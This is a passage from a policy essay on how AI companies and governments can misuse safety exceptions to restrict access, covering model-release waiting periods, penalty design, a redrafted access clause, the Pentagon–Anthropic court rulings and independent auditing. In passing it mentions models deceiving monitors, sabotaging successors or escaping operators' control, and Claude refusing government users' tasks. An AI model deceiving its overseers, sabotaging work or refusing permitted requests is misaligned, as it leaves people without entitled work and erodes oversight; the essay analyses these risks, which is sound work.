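Jeremy Howard's proposal in June would have bound only the laboratory with the best model, but later proposals would bind every laboratory. *Beware delaying public deployment* recommends that companies release a model to the public before using it for their own AI research, at least once models can automate all or nearly all of that research. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would allow laboratories to use only publicly released models for internal research. He expects this to make their progress more visible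 without hurting their revenue much, but doesn't think it would slow AI development enough by itself.

At the end of November, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period before a company may use a new model to help build a more capable one. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) describes the wait as 60 to 90 days at first and possibly much longer later. Patel would also require the public to have had access to the model for at least 90 days. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

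| Proposal | Who it binds | What it forbids | When the ban ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard | The leading laboratory | Using its best model for frontier research | When another laboratory leads |
| Brinton | All laboratories | Using an unreleased model for internal research | On public release |
| Amodei | All laboratories, by law | Using a new model to help build a more capable one | After 60 to 90 days at first |
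| Patel | The whole industry | Using a new model to build its successor | After at least 90 days of public use |
| Self-binding rule | Any company that uses the exception | Using a capability for a purpose it refuses to others | When it lifts the restriction |

Patel argues that if a company's monitors can't catch a user building a bioweapon, the company can't trust those monitors to catch a model sabotaging its successor. In his view, every problem a company must solve before releasing a model publicly must also be solved before letting the model build the next one. The argument is persuasive if the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, but less so if it comes from users, because a well-behaved model can be safe to use for research and still be unsafe to sell to people who might misuse it.

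The self-binding rule allows for this difference because it stops a company from using a model only for the purpose it denies to others. If Alder withholds a model because criminals could use it to break into banks, its engineers may still use it to design a website. But if Alder refuses to help others build training software, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, it has to stop using the model to build its own training software. Alternatively, it can say what safeguards a developer needs, meet that standard itself and serve everyone else who meets it.

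Patel's rule would not have solved the problem with Fable 5. He thinks it might be sensible for public models to refuse frontier research, so that adversaries can't use them for it during the waiting period. A company could then satisfy his rule with a public version that refuses such work, while its own staff use a version that does it. The proposals that require public release also pressure companies to release a model early, since their own research has to wait until they do. Patel would still give them time to build safeguards. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that early release probably increases the short-term risk of misuse, and says the biggest drawback of early release is plausibly that it speeds up other developers' AI research.

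#### What if safety researchers need the model?

The best argument against a strict self-binding rule is that a company has to use a dangerous model to learn how to make it safe. Researchers can't test a filter meant to catch exploits without getting the model to write some, and they can't find out whether the model will deceive its monitors without running it. A complete ban could even prolong the restriction, because the company would have no way to show that its safeguards worked. *Beware delaying public deployment* gives this argument some weight but favors trying models first on work with lower stakes than AI research.

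The rule therefore needs an exemption for safety research, which a company could abuse like any other safety exception. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* calls the border between frontier development and safety research extremely blurry. For example, a better method of making a model follow instructions improves both the model's safety and its sales.

Alder should have to register each safety project before it starts, log how its staff use the model, and offer qualified outside researchers the same access on the same conditions. The last requirement reveals the most about a company's motives, because a company that wants a private advantage has a reason to refuse competent help, while one that only wants to understand a danger should welcome it. Because outsiders increase the risk of leaks, they may have to work on the company's premises.

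### Why an exit needs a price

Even a well-drafted exception is tempting if there is no penalty for using it. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a government uses the escape clause when the political benefit of protecting its industry exceeds the penalty, *k*.

The governments agree on *k*, the penalty for using the clause, before either knows which of them will need it first. Each therefore wants a penalty low enough to bear but high enough to restrain the other. Rosendorff and Milner add that a government that special interests can easily capture would prefer a lower penalty. A company writing its own pledge has nobody to bargain with, and if it expects to profit from the exception, it will probably set the penalty at zero.

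Trade agreements suggest that countries use an exception less often when they must compensate those it harms. Rosendorff and Milner report that countries invoked GATT's escape clause, which entitled injured exporters to compensation or retaliation, 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the antidumping rules, which let them tax unfairly cheap imports without compensating anyone, more than two thousand times from 1970. The escape clause also required stronger proof of injury, which may explain part of the difference.

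Governments also avoided the official safeguard process by pressing exporters into "voluntary" limits on products such as cars and steel, which the WTO calls grey area measures. The Agreement on Safeguards banned these limits and made official safeguards easier to use. A country using one is still supposed to offer compensation, and if talks fail within 30 days, the injured exporters may retaliate to an equal extent. But they may not retaliate in the first three years if imports have risen in absolute terms and the safeguard follows the rules.

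If drafters of AI commitments make the safety exception burdensome to use but leave easier exits open, Alder will stop citing safety and raise Birch's price or claim a shortage of chips. The clause must therefore also forbid Alder from imposing the same restriction by other means. The three-year rule also shows that the consequences of using an exception can depend on conduct, since a government that breaks the rules loses its protection from retaliation.

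### How large should the price be?

A small model shows why a fixed price works badly for safety. It uses three quantities:

- *G* is the company's commercial gain from the restriction.
- *B* is the company's own benefit from averting a real danger, such as avoiding a lawsuit or damage to its reputation.
- *k* is the price of using the exception.

A company using a pretext gains *G* and pays *k*, so it gives up if *k* is greater than *G*. A company facing a real danger gets the commercial gain and also averts the danger, so it goes ahead if *k* is less than *G* + *B*. The price deters pretexts without deterring honest use only if

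> *G* < *k* < *G* + *B*

If *G* is 10 and *B* is 4, any price between 10 and 14 works. At 12, a pretextual restriction loses 2 and an honest one gains 2.

Suppose the danger falls mainly on other people. A bioweapon might do enormous harm to the public but very little to Alder, so *B* might be only 1. The price would then have to be between 10 and 11. At 12, Alder would lose 1 by acting on a real danger, so a purely self-interested company would not act. Nobody can estimate a company's commercial gain precisely enough to set a price within that range. A fixed price is therefore most likely to deter honest caution when the danger falls mainly on the public.

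The solution is to charge nothing for using the exception and impose a penalty only if a reviewer later strikes the restriction down. Suppose the penalty is 20, and the reviewer strikes down 60 per cent of pretextual restrictions and 5 per cent of honest ones. The expected penalty is then 12 for a pretextual restriction (0.6 × 20) and 1 for an honest one (0.05 × 20).

| Expected result for the company | Pretext | Real danger, *B* = 4 | Real danger, *B* = 1 |
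|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 12 | −2 | +2 | −1 |
| Penalty of 20 after an adverse review | −2 | +13 | +10 |

The drafter also has much more room for error. With *B* at 1, any penalty between about 17 and 220 deters pretexts and leaves honest restrictions worthwhile, whereas a fixed price had to lie between 10 and 11. But this wider range depends on how well the reviewer can tell pretexts from honest restrictions. If the reviewer struck down 30 per cent of both, the penalty would have to lie between about 33 and 37, which is proportionally as narrow as the range for the fixed price.

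The self-binding rule also helps by reducing *G*. If half of Alder's gain of 10 came from keeping the capability for its own use, the rule would cut the gain to 5, and a penalty of just over 8 would deter a pretext.

The penalty can still discourage a company that has nothing to gain commercially. If *G* is zero and *B* is 1, the expected penalty of 1 cancels the whole benefit. The clause should therefore waive the penalty when the company can show that it did not profit from the restriction.

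Paying the penalty to the customers who lost access would give them a reason to complain, although it would also encourage some weak complaints. English and American courts may refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is far out of proportion to the loss, so a large penalty might need to be authorized by statute.

### The redrafted clause

Here is a version with all these changes. It assumes that there is an independent reviewer, and its numbers are illustrative.

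> The company will offer its models to all customers on equal terms. It may refuse, delay, weaken or raise the price of access for safety or security reasons only under the rules below, and it will not use any other term to achieve the same result.
>
> 1. The restriction must address one of these dangers: help with weapons capable of mass killing; working attacks on computer systems; theft of model weights; a model acting to escape its operators' control.
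> 2. The danger must have reached a threshold that the company gave to the reviewer before releasing the model.
> 3. The restriction must be necessary, meaning that no milder measure reasonably available would give the level of protection the company has chosen. The customer keeps every service unrelated to the danger.
> 4. The company must treat customers who pose an equal danger equally and offer them the same ways to regain access.
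> 5. On the day the restriction begins, the company must tell the customer and the reviewer in writing which danger the restriction addresses, which threshold the danger reached and how the customer can regain access. The company may withhold from the customer, but not from the reviewer, details that would help an attacker.
> 6. The restriction ends after 90 days unless the company shows, with new evidence, that the restriction is still necessary and that the company has been working on a milder alternative.
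> 7. The company must keep all tests, drafts and messages about the restriction for five years.
> 8. While the company withholds a capability from others for some purpose, it may not use the capability for that purpose itself. It may still study the danger and build safeguards in projects that it registers with the reviewer in advance and opens to qualified outsiders on the same conditions.
> 9. If a serious danger is not on the list or has no threshold, the company may act against it once, for 30 days. Rules 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8 still apply.
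> 10. If the reviewer finds that a restriction broke these rules, the company must lift it and pay the affected customers twice what the company stood to gain. The reviewer will waive the payment if the company shows that it did not profit.

Under this clause, Alder could still act on Birch's forty requests for malicious code if Alder's threshold was twenty-five. It would have to block only the malicious requests, unless it could show that this would not work, and treat any other customer over the threshold the same way. Alder could not switch off a capability for Birch and eleven other small competitors while leaving it on for Cedar, unless Cedar's users really were less dangerous.

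A company has reason not to sign this, because it is long, exposes internal messages to an outsider, and could be expensive. A startup with ten employees might reasonably adopt only the list, the written reasons and the end date, which cost little.

### What better wording cannot fix

No list covers a danger that its drafters failed to imagine. Rule 9 gives the company 30 days, which may be enough to add a new entry to the list but not to understand a new kind of attack. A longer period would protect the public better against unforeseen dangers, but it would also give a company more time to profit from an invented one.

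Definitions also tend to contain vague words of their own. The redrafted clause replaces "security" with "working attacks on computer systems", and someone then has to decide whether a program that crashes a server one time in fifty is working. If the drafter defines "working" as "reliable enough to cause serious harm", people can still disagree about which harms are serious.

The same thing happened with Fable 5. Anthropic's phrase "frontier LLM development" sounds specific, and the model's system card gave examples. Yet a reader commenting on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reported that, after the filter became visible, the model passed a request to Opus 4.8 while they were checking the mathematics in a published machine learning paper. Worked examples of what the rule does *not* cover would probably have helped more than a longer definition. But a company can always argue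 that a new case differs from the examples, and its reading will stand if nobody else has the power to decide.

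## Who can check a claimed safety reason

The redrafted clause gives Alder's customers very little unless its reviewer can do the job. A reviewer needs five things:

- **Access** to the evidence, including tests and messages from before the decision.
- **Expertise** to understand it.
- **Independence** from the invoker, and from the competitors who complain about it.
- **Speed**, so that the answer comes while the restriction still matters.
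- **Power** to lift a restriction that fails.

Courts, regulators, outside auditors and company boards each have some of these:

| Reviewer | Access | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Good once a case begins | Borrowed from experts | Strong | Slow, apart from temporary orders | Strong, where a law applies |
| Regulator | As much as the law grants | Good if it can pay for staff | Fair towards companies, weak towards its own government | Moderate | Depends on the law |
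| Outside auditor | As much as the company or a law grants | Strong | Weak if the company chooses and pays | Fast if already inside | Usually only publicity |
| Company board | Complete in theory | Mixed | Weak | Fast | Strong in theory |

Boards have proved less effective in practice than they look in theory. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Helen Toner, one of those directors, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. By contrast, when METR reviews Anthropic's reports, it understands the evidence and has seen much of it, but it can only criticise.

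A sensible arrangement would have an auditor already inside the company establish the facts, since it can do so quickly, and a regulator or court decide the consequences. When a government invokes a safety exception, a court is usually the only reviewer independent of that government.

### Comparing a reason with the record

A court can test a stated reason by comparing it with the paperwork behind the decision. In March 2018 the US Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

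The documents in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) did not match the stated reason. Ross began working to add the question about a week after taking office, and nothing from that time mentioned voting rights. His staff asked the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration office to request the question, without success. The Justice Department's civil rights staff requested it only after Ross had approached the attorney general, and the department then declined to discuss other ways of getting the data.

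The Supreme Court held that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross could reasonably have chosen to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, and that having political motives as well as the official one would not have made his decision unlawful. But it refused, by five votes to four, to accept a reason that seemed "contrived". The administration dropped the question two weeks later.

The challengers won because they had seen documents and testimony from outside the official file, which American courts seldom allow. They also had to wait fifteen months after the announcement for a ruling. The law they used, the Administrative Procedure Act, cannot be used to challenge export controls.

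### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 two courts reviewed the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic endangered national security and reached opposite results on largely the same events. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fuller account.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred, among other uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon demanded a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law.

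On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from sensitive Pentagon systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions, on the grounds that the company was essential to national security.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including any unrelated to the military. The Pentagon could keep using Claude for up to six months.

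Hegseth then made formal designations under two laws. Anthropic challenged in California the one made under an older defence procurement law. It had to challenge the other, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress requires challenges under that law to go there.

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, which protects free speech. She also held that it had denied the company a fair hearing and broken the procurement law. She found several signs of pretext:

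- **The justification came after the decision.** Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, signed a four-page risk memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Michael was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic, and the Pentagon's own regulations assigned the risk assessment to a different official.
- **The reason changed.** On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. A week later he mentioned only the danger that a future version might contain hidden changes.
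- **The Pentagon did not act as if it feared sabotage.** Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude. The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.
- **Nobody had examined milder measures.** The law required Hegseth to explain to Congress which ones he had considered. He sent six identical letters to congressional committees without any such explanation.

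The change of reason mattered because the first reason was wrong. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see, alter or switch off a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

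Lin applied the but-for test from *Mt. Healthy* and held that the government had not proved it would have done the same without Anthropic's criticism. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who had supported the government in the Washington case, agreed with Lin that the words "national security" cannot end judicial review. But he thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential tool. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to forbid a company that makes boots for the army from using Claude in its accounts department.

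### The appeals ruling

A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed using Claude in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed.

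In a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas rejected the free speech claim because of the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and the Pentagon had responded by giving it a contract. The Pentagon acted against the company only when the negotiations failed. He concluded that it did so because Anthropic had refused the contract term, and gave little weight to Hegseth's angry language.

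Judge Karen Henderson dissented. As Reason reports, she concluded that the 2018 law did not authorise the Pentagon's action, so she did not need to decide whether the motive was retaliation. At the May hearing, she had said she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic and had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

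### Why the courts disagreed

Part of the answer is that the judges were not reviewing quite the same thing:

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| What Anthropic challenged | The orders to agencies and contractors, and one designation | The other designation |
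| Who had to prove the motive | The government, once Anthropic had shown that speech was a substantial motive | Anthropic |

The difference in wording between the two laws matters a lot. A company that openly tells its customer what its product will refuse to do is hardly an adversary subverting a system. It is easier, though still a stretch, to call it a person who manipulates how a product functions. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Henderson disagreed with her colleagues about the same law, so the wording alone did not determine the result.

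The judges also drew different conclusions from the same incidents. In one that Lin examined, Claude had refused requests from a public health agency, but the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem. In another, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in the overseas operation, but nobody tried to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Lin concluded that these incidents gave no basis for fearing sabotage. The Washington majority required less evidence, because it asked whether the Pentagon could reasonably doubt that Claude would follow instructions.

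Deference to the government explains some of the rest. In April the Washington court had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the military's technology during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin accepted that she owed the government deference on security, but not on whether it had violated the First Amendment.

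Neither court's argument from timing is convincing. Lin noted that the government acted a day after Amodei criticised it in public, and Katsas noted that it acted when Amodei refused the contract term. Both are right, but Amodei made the criticism and the refusal in the same statement, so no one can tell from the timing which of them motivated the government.

The fit between the measure and the stated danger is a better guide. The ban on contractors' unrelated business did nothing to protect military computers, and the government conceded that no statute authorised it, so punishment is the likelier explanation for the wider orders. Excluding Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain at least addresses the stated worry, so the designation upheld in Washington is harder to call a pretext, though it may still have been unnecessary. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block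 US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued the Pentagon could simply choose not to buy the model. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

Anthropic's win in California did not lift both of its designations. A week after Lin's ruling, Michael announced that the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic said that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive.

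The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the government.

The two cases also give a fair idea of how fast courts move. Lin temporarily blocked the orders 17 days after Anthropic sued, but her full ruling took 171 days. The Washington ruling took 200 days, even though the court had agreed to hurry, and the designation stayed in force during that time.

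### Reviewing secret evidence

The Pentagon filed its whole record on the California court's public docket, so Lin could quote the memo and anyone could judge her reading of it. When evidence is too sensitive to publish, as it often is, closed review lets a judge or another cleared person examine it privately. The three main versions of closed review differ in who can argue against the party claiming the safety reason.

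In the simplest arrangement, a judge reviews the evidence with only the government present. America's Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court handles most requests for national security wiretaps this way. Its judges approved all four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former campaign adviser to Donald Trump. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in those applications.

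The inspector general then sampled 29 other applications. The FBI could not find the supporting files for four, and the other 25 all contained apparent errors, although the Justice Department later judged only two errors material. A judge who hears only one side can check whether its story is consistent, but is unlikely to notice what it left out.

Britain adds a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who sees the secret evidence and argues for the excluded person. After seeing it, the advocate generally needs permission to discuss the case with that person, so a false claim may go unanswered because the only person who could disprove it never hears it. In *A. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that detainees must learn enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions.

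Special advocates sometimes catch errors. In 2006, one noticed that the government's secret evidence about a forged passport contradicted what the government had said in another case. The advocate happened to be working on both cases, and similar errors may have gone unnoticed where no advocate had that luck. Nobody can say how often closed review goes wrong, because outsiders cannot read the evidence or many of the judgments.

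The third version lets the challenger's own lawyers see the material if they promise not to show it to their client. American trade authorities use this arrangement for companies' confidential prices and costs. It would suit most disputes between AI companies, where the secrets are commercial. For example, Birch's lawyers could read Alder's detection logs without Birch's engineers learning how to evade the detector.

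In all three versions, whoever invokes the exception should disclose whatever is not secret. In August 2026, a month before ruling against Anthropic, the Washington appeals court held that the Pentagon should have warned Hesai, a Chinese technology company, before labelling it a Chinese military company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarises the rule as requiring the government to give notice, disclose its unclassified evidence and allow a written reply, unless it can show a particular need for urgency. Doing this reduces security very little, and would probably have exposed the Pentagon's mistake about remote access to Claude before Anthropic's designation.

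### What an outside auditor could establish

Auditors can check a company's safety claims without waiting for a lawsuit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and co-authors, proposes that outside experts verify AI companies' claims about safety and security, using secure access to non-public information. It defines four assurance levels. The first is a limited audit over a fixed period, similar to the best outside testing that companies already accept. At the fourth, auditors would check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tried to deceive them. This level might be enough to support an international treaty.

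Brundage and his co-authors recommended the first level for frontier developers in general, and the second level, which gives auditors deeper access, as an early goal for the most advanced developers. Checking a safety exception requires roughly the second level. Testing can show that a model is dangerous, but an auditor also has to read internal records and interview staff to find out why the company restricted a particular customer.

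Suppose an auditor examines Alder's suspension of Birch. She can establish several things that Birch cannot:

- Whether the evidence existed before the decision. File histories and backups would show whether the security team counted the forty requests before or after the head of sales complained.
- Whether Alder had set its threshold of twenty-five requests by then.
- Whether anyone tested a filter before choosing a full suspension.
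- Whether Alder's own coding assistant kept the capability.
- Whether Alder treated similar customers alike.

Access helps most with the last of these. Suppose 40 accounts passed the threshold in a year, and 8 of them belonged to competitors. Alder suspended all 8 of those, but only 8 of the other 32. If Alder had picked its 16 suspensions at random, the chance that they would include all 8 competitors would be about 1 in 6,000. Birch could not make this calculation because it knows only about its own account.

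Even that figure wouldn't prove a pretext, because the competitors' requests might have been more dangerous. To check, the auditor would have to read a sample from both groups without knowing which customer sent each request. If the two groups look equally dangerous, Alder would need to explain why it treated them differently. No audit can show what the chief executive sincerely believed, or how much danger Alder ought to tolerate.

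#### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on the company for work has a reason to find nothing wrong. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the following year.

There is good experimental evidence that auditors report more truthfully when the companies they check don't choose or pay them and someone rechecks their work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in Gujarat, India, that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under this system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of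 their readings. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

AI companies could easily copy the basic change made in Gujarat by paying into a common fund and having someone else choose the auditor. But Gujarat had many auditors to choose from, while few people can audit a frontier laboratory, and a company's motives are harder to measure than smoke.

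### Staff who know the real reason

Employees who took part in a conversation can describe it even if it left no record for an auditor to find. They are often the only people outside the leadership who know why a company imposed a restriction, and they have a lot to lose by revealing the reason. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after the press reported it.

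California's Senate Bill 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the bill or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These rules help when a company hides a danger, but much less when it exaggerates or invents one.

The special protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A sales assistant who reads the message asking for "a security reason" to drop Birch would not qualify. An employee who reports a false safety excuse is also reporting that there is less danger than the company says, so they may have nothing illegal to report unless the excuse is a materially misleading public statement about catastrophic risk or breaks some other law.

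The redrafted clause could fill this gap by letting any employee send the reviewer documents about a restriction, and by treating retaliation as a breach. Some reports would be mistaken or malicious. For example, a junior engineer may see the sales message but not the security team's evidence. The reviewer should therefore treat a report as a reason to check the records, which are better evidence than one person's account. Sending secrets to a confidential reviewer is also safer than sending them to a newspaper, as frustrated employees often do.

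### Acting first and justifying later

Some dangers require action before anyone can check the claimed safety reason. American surveillance law offers a workable model for such cases. In an emergency, the attorney general may start a national security wiretap without a court order, but must apply for one within seven days and stop if the judge refuses.

The supply-chain law of 2018 copies only half of this. The D.C. Circuit explains that an agency head may act before giving notice if the need is urgent, but must then give notice and a chance to respond "as soon as practicable". The law sets no fixed deadline, and the urgent action does not lapse. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it received the determination, dated 3 March, on 19 March. According to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic did not report until 4 June that the Pentagon had ruled on its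 request to reconsider.

A better procedure would set dates. Here is one for Alder:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Alder suspends the account and tells Birch and the reviewer which danger it is acting on |
| 3 | Alder files its evidence, and Birch gets a version without the sensitive details |
| 10 | Birch replies |
| 21 | The reviewer decides |
| 28 | The suspension lapses unless the reviewer has upheld it |

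Suppose that on a Friday night Alder finds someone using Birch's account to write ransomware and attack hospitals with it. Alder cuts off the account within minutes, without asking permission. On Monday it files the logs, its threshold, and a list of what it did about every other account over the threshold that year. Birch replies that a criminal had stolen an employee's password, that it has closed the login, and that it now checks every user's identity.

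The reviewer then has two questions, which need different evidence. The first is whether Alder acted properly on Friday, and it did, given what it knew at the time. The second is whether the suspension should continue. Given what everybody knows now, it should end, as long as Birch's new checks work. Alder has to restore the account but owes no penalty. If the reviewer judged Friday's decision with hindsight, honest companies would hesitate to act the next time something similar happened.

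If Alder files nothing by day 3, the suspension should end at once. An invoker that acted on evidence can hand that evidence over within three days, even if analysing it takes longer. The deadline is meant largely to make things difficult for an invoker that still has to write its justification from scratch.

The automatic lapse is the riskiest part, because a dangerous customer could regain access if an overworked reviewer is late. The reviewer should be able to extend the suspension once, for 14 days, after finding that the evidence so far makes a serious danger plausible. For the worst dangers, such as help with a pathogen, the block on the dangerous capability should stay until the reviewer rejects it, while the customer's other access returns on schedule.

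Under these rules, evidence for Lutnick's order against Fable 5 would have been due by 15 June, and Anthropic could have answered by 22 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, so the procedure might not have shortened them by much. But Lutnick would have had to answer questions like the ones members of Congress sent him. The Pentagon would have had trouble claiming an emergency, since it planned to keep using Claude for up to six months.

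### Leaks, capture and judges out of their depth

Each additional reviewer adds some risk of a leak. The risk is small when many people have already seen the material, as with Anthropic's unredacted Risk Reports. It is larger when an auditor works for several laboratories, because a spy who got into the auditor's files would have secrets from all of them. Auditors should therefore read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises and take away only their conclusions.

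Capture is harder to prevent because most people who understand frontier models have worked for a laboratory, own shares in one or hope to work for one. Random assignment and a common fund remove the most direct pressure, and barring reviewers from working for the company for a few years afterwards would remove some more. A government reviewer can also serve the government's own interests, as Michael did when he wrote the risk assessment during his own negotiation. The person who negotiates with a company should therefore never also certify that it is dangerous.

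Most of the disputed points in the Anthropic cases required no technical knowledge of AI, such as when Michael wrote his memo, what "manipulate" means and whether anyone had considered a milder measure. The complaint that judges do not understand AI is partly fair, and a judge should not have to decide whether a model can help make a pathogen, but a court can appoint its own expert when the case depends on such a question. The main technical question was whether Anthropic could reach into a deployed model. The government conceded the point after the company's head of public sector explained in a court declaration how deployment works. Michael had negotiated with the company for three months, apparently without anyone asking about this.
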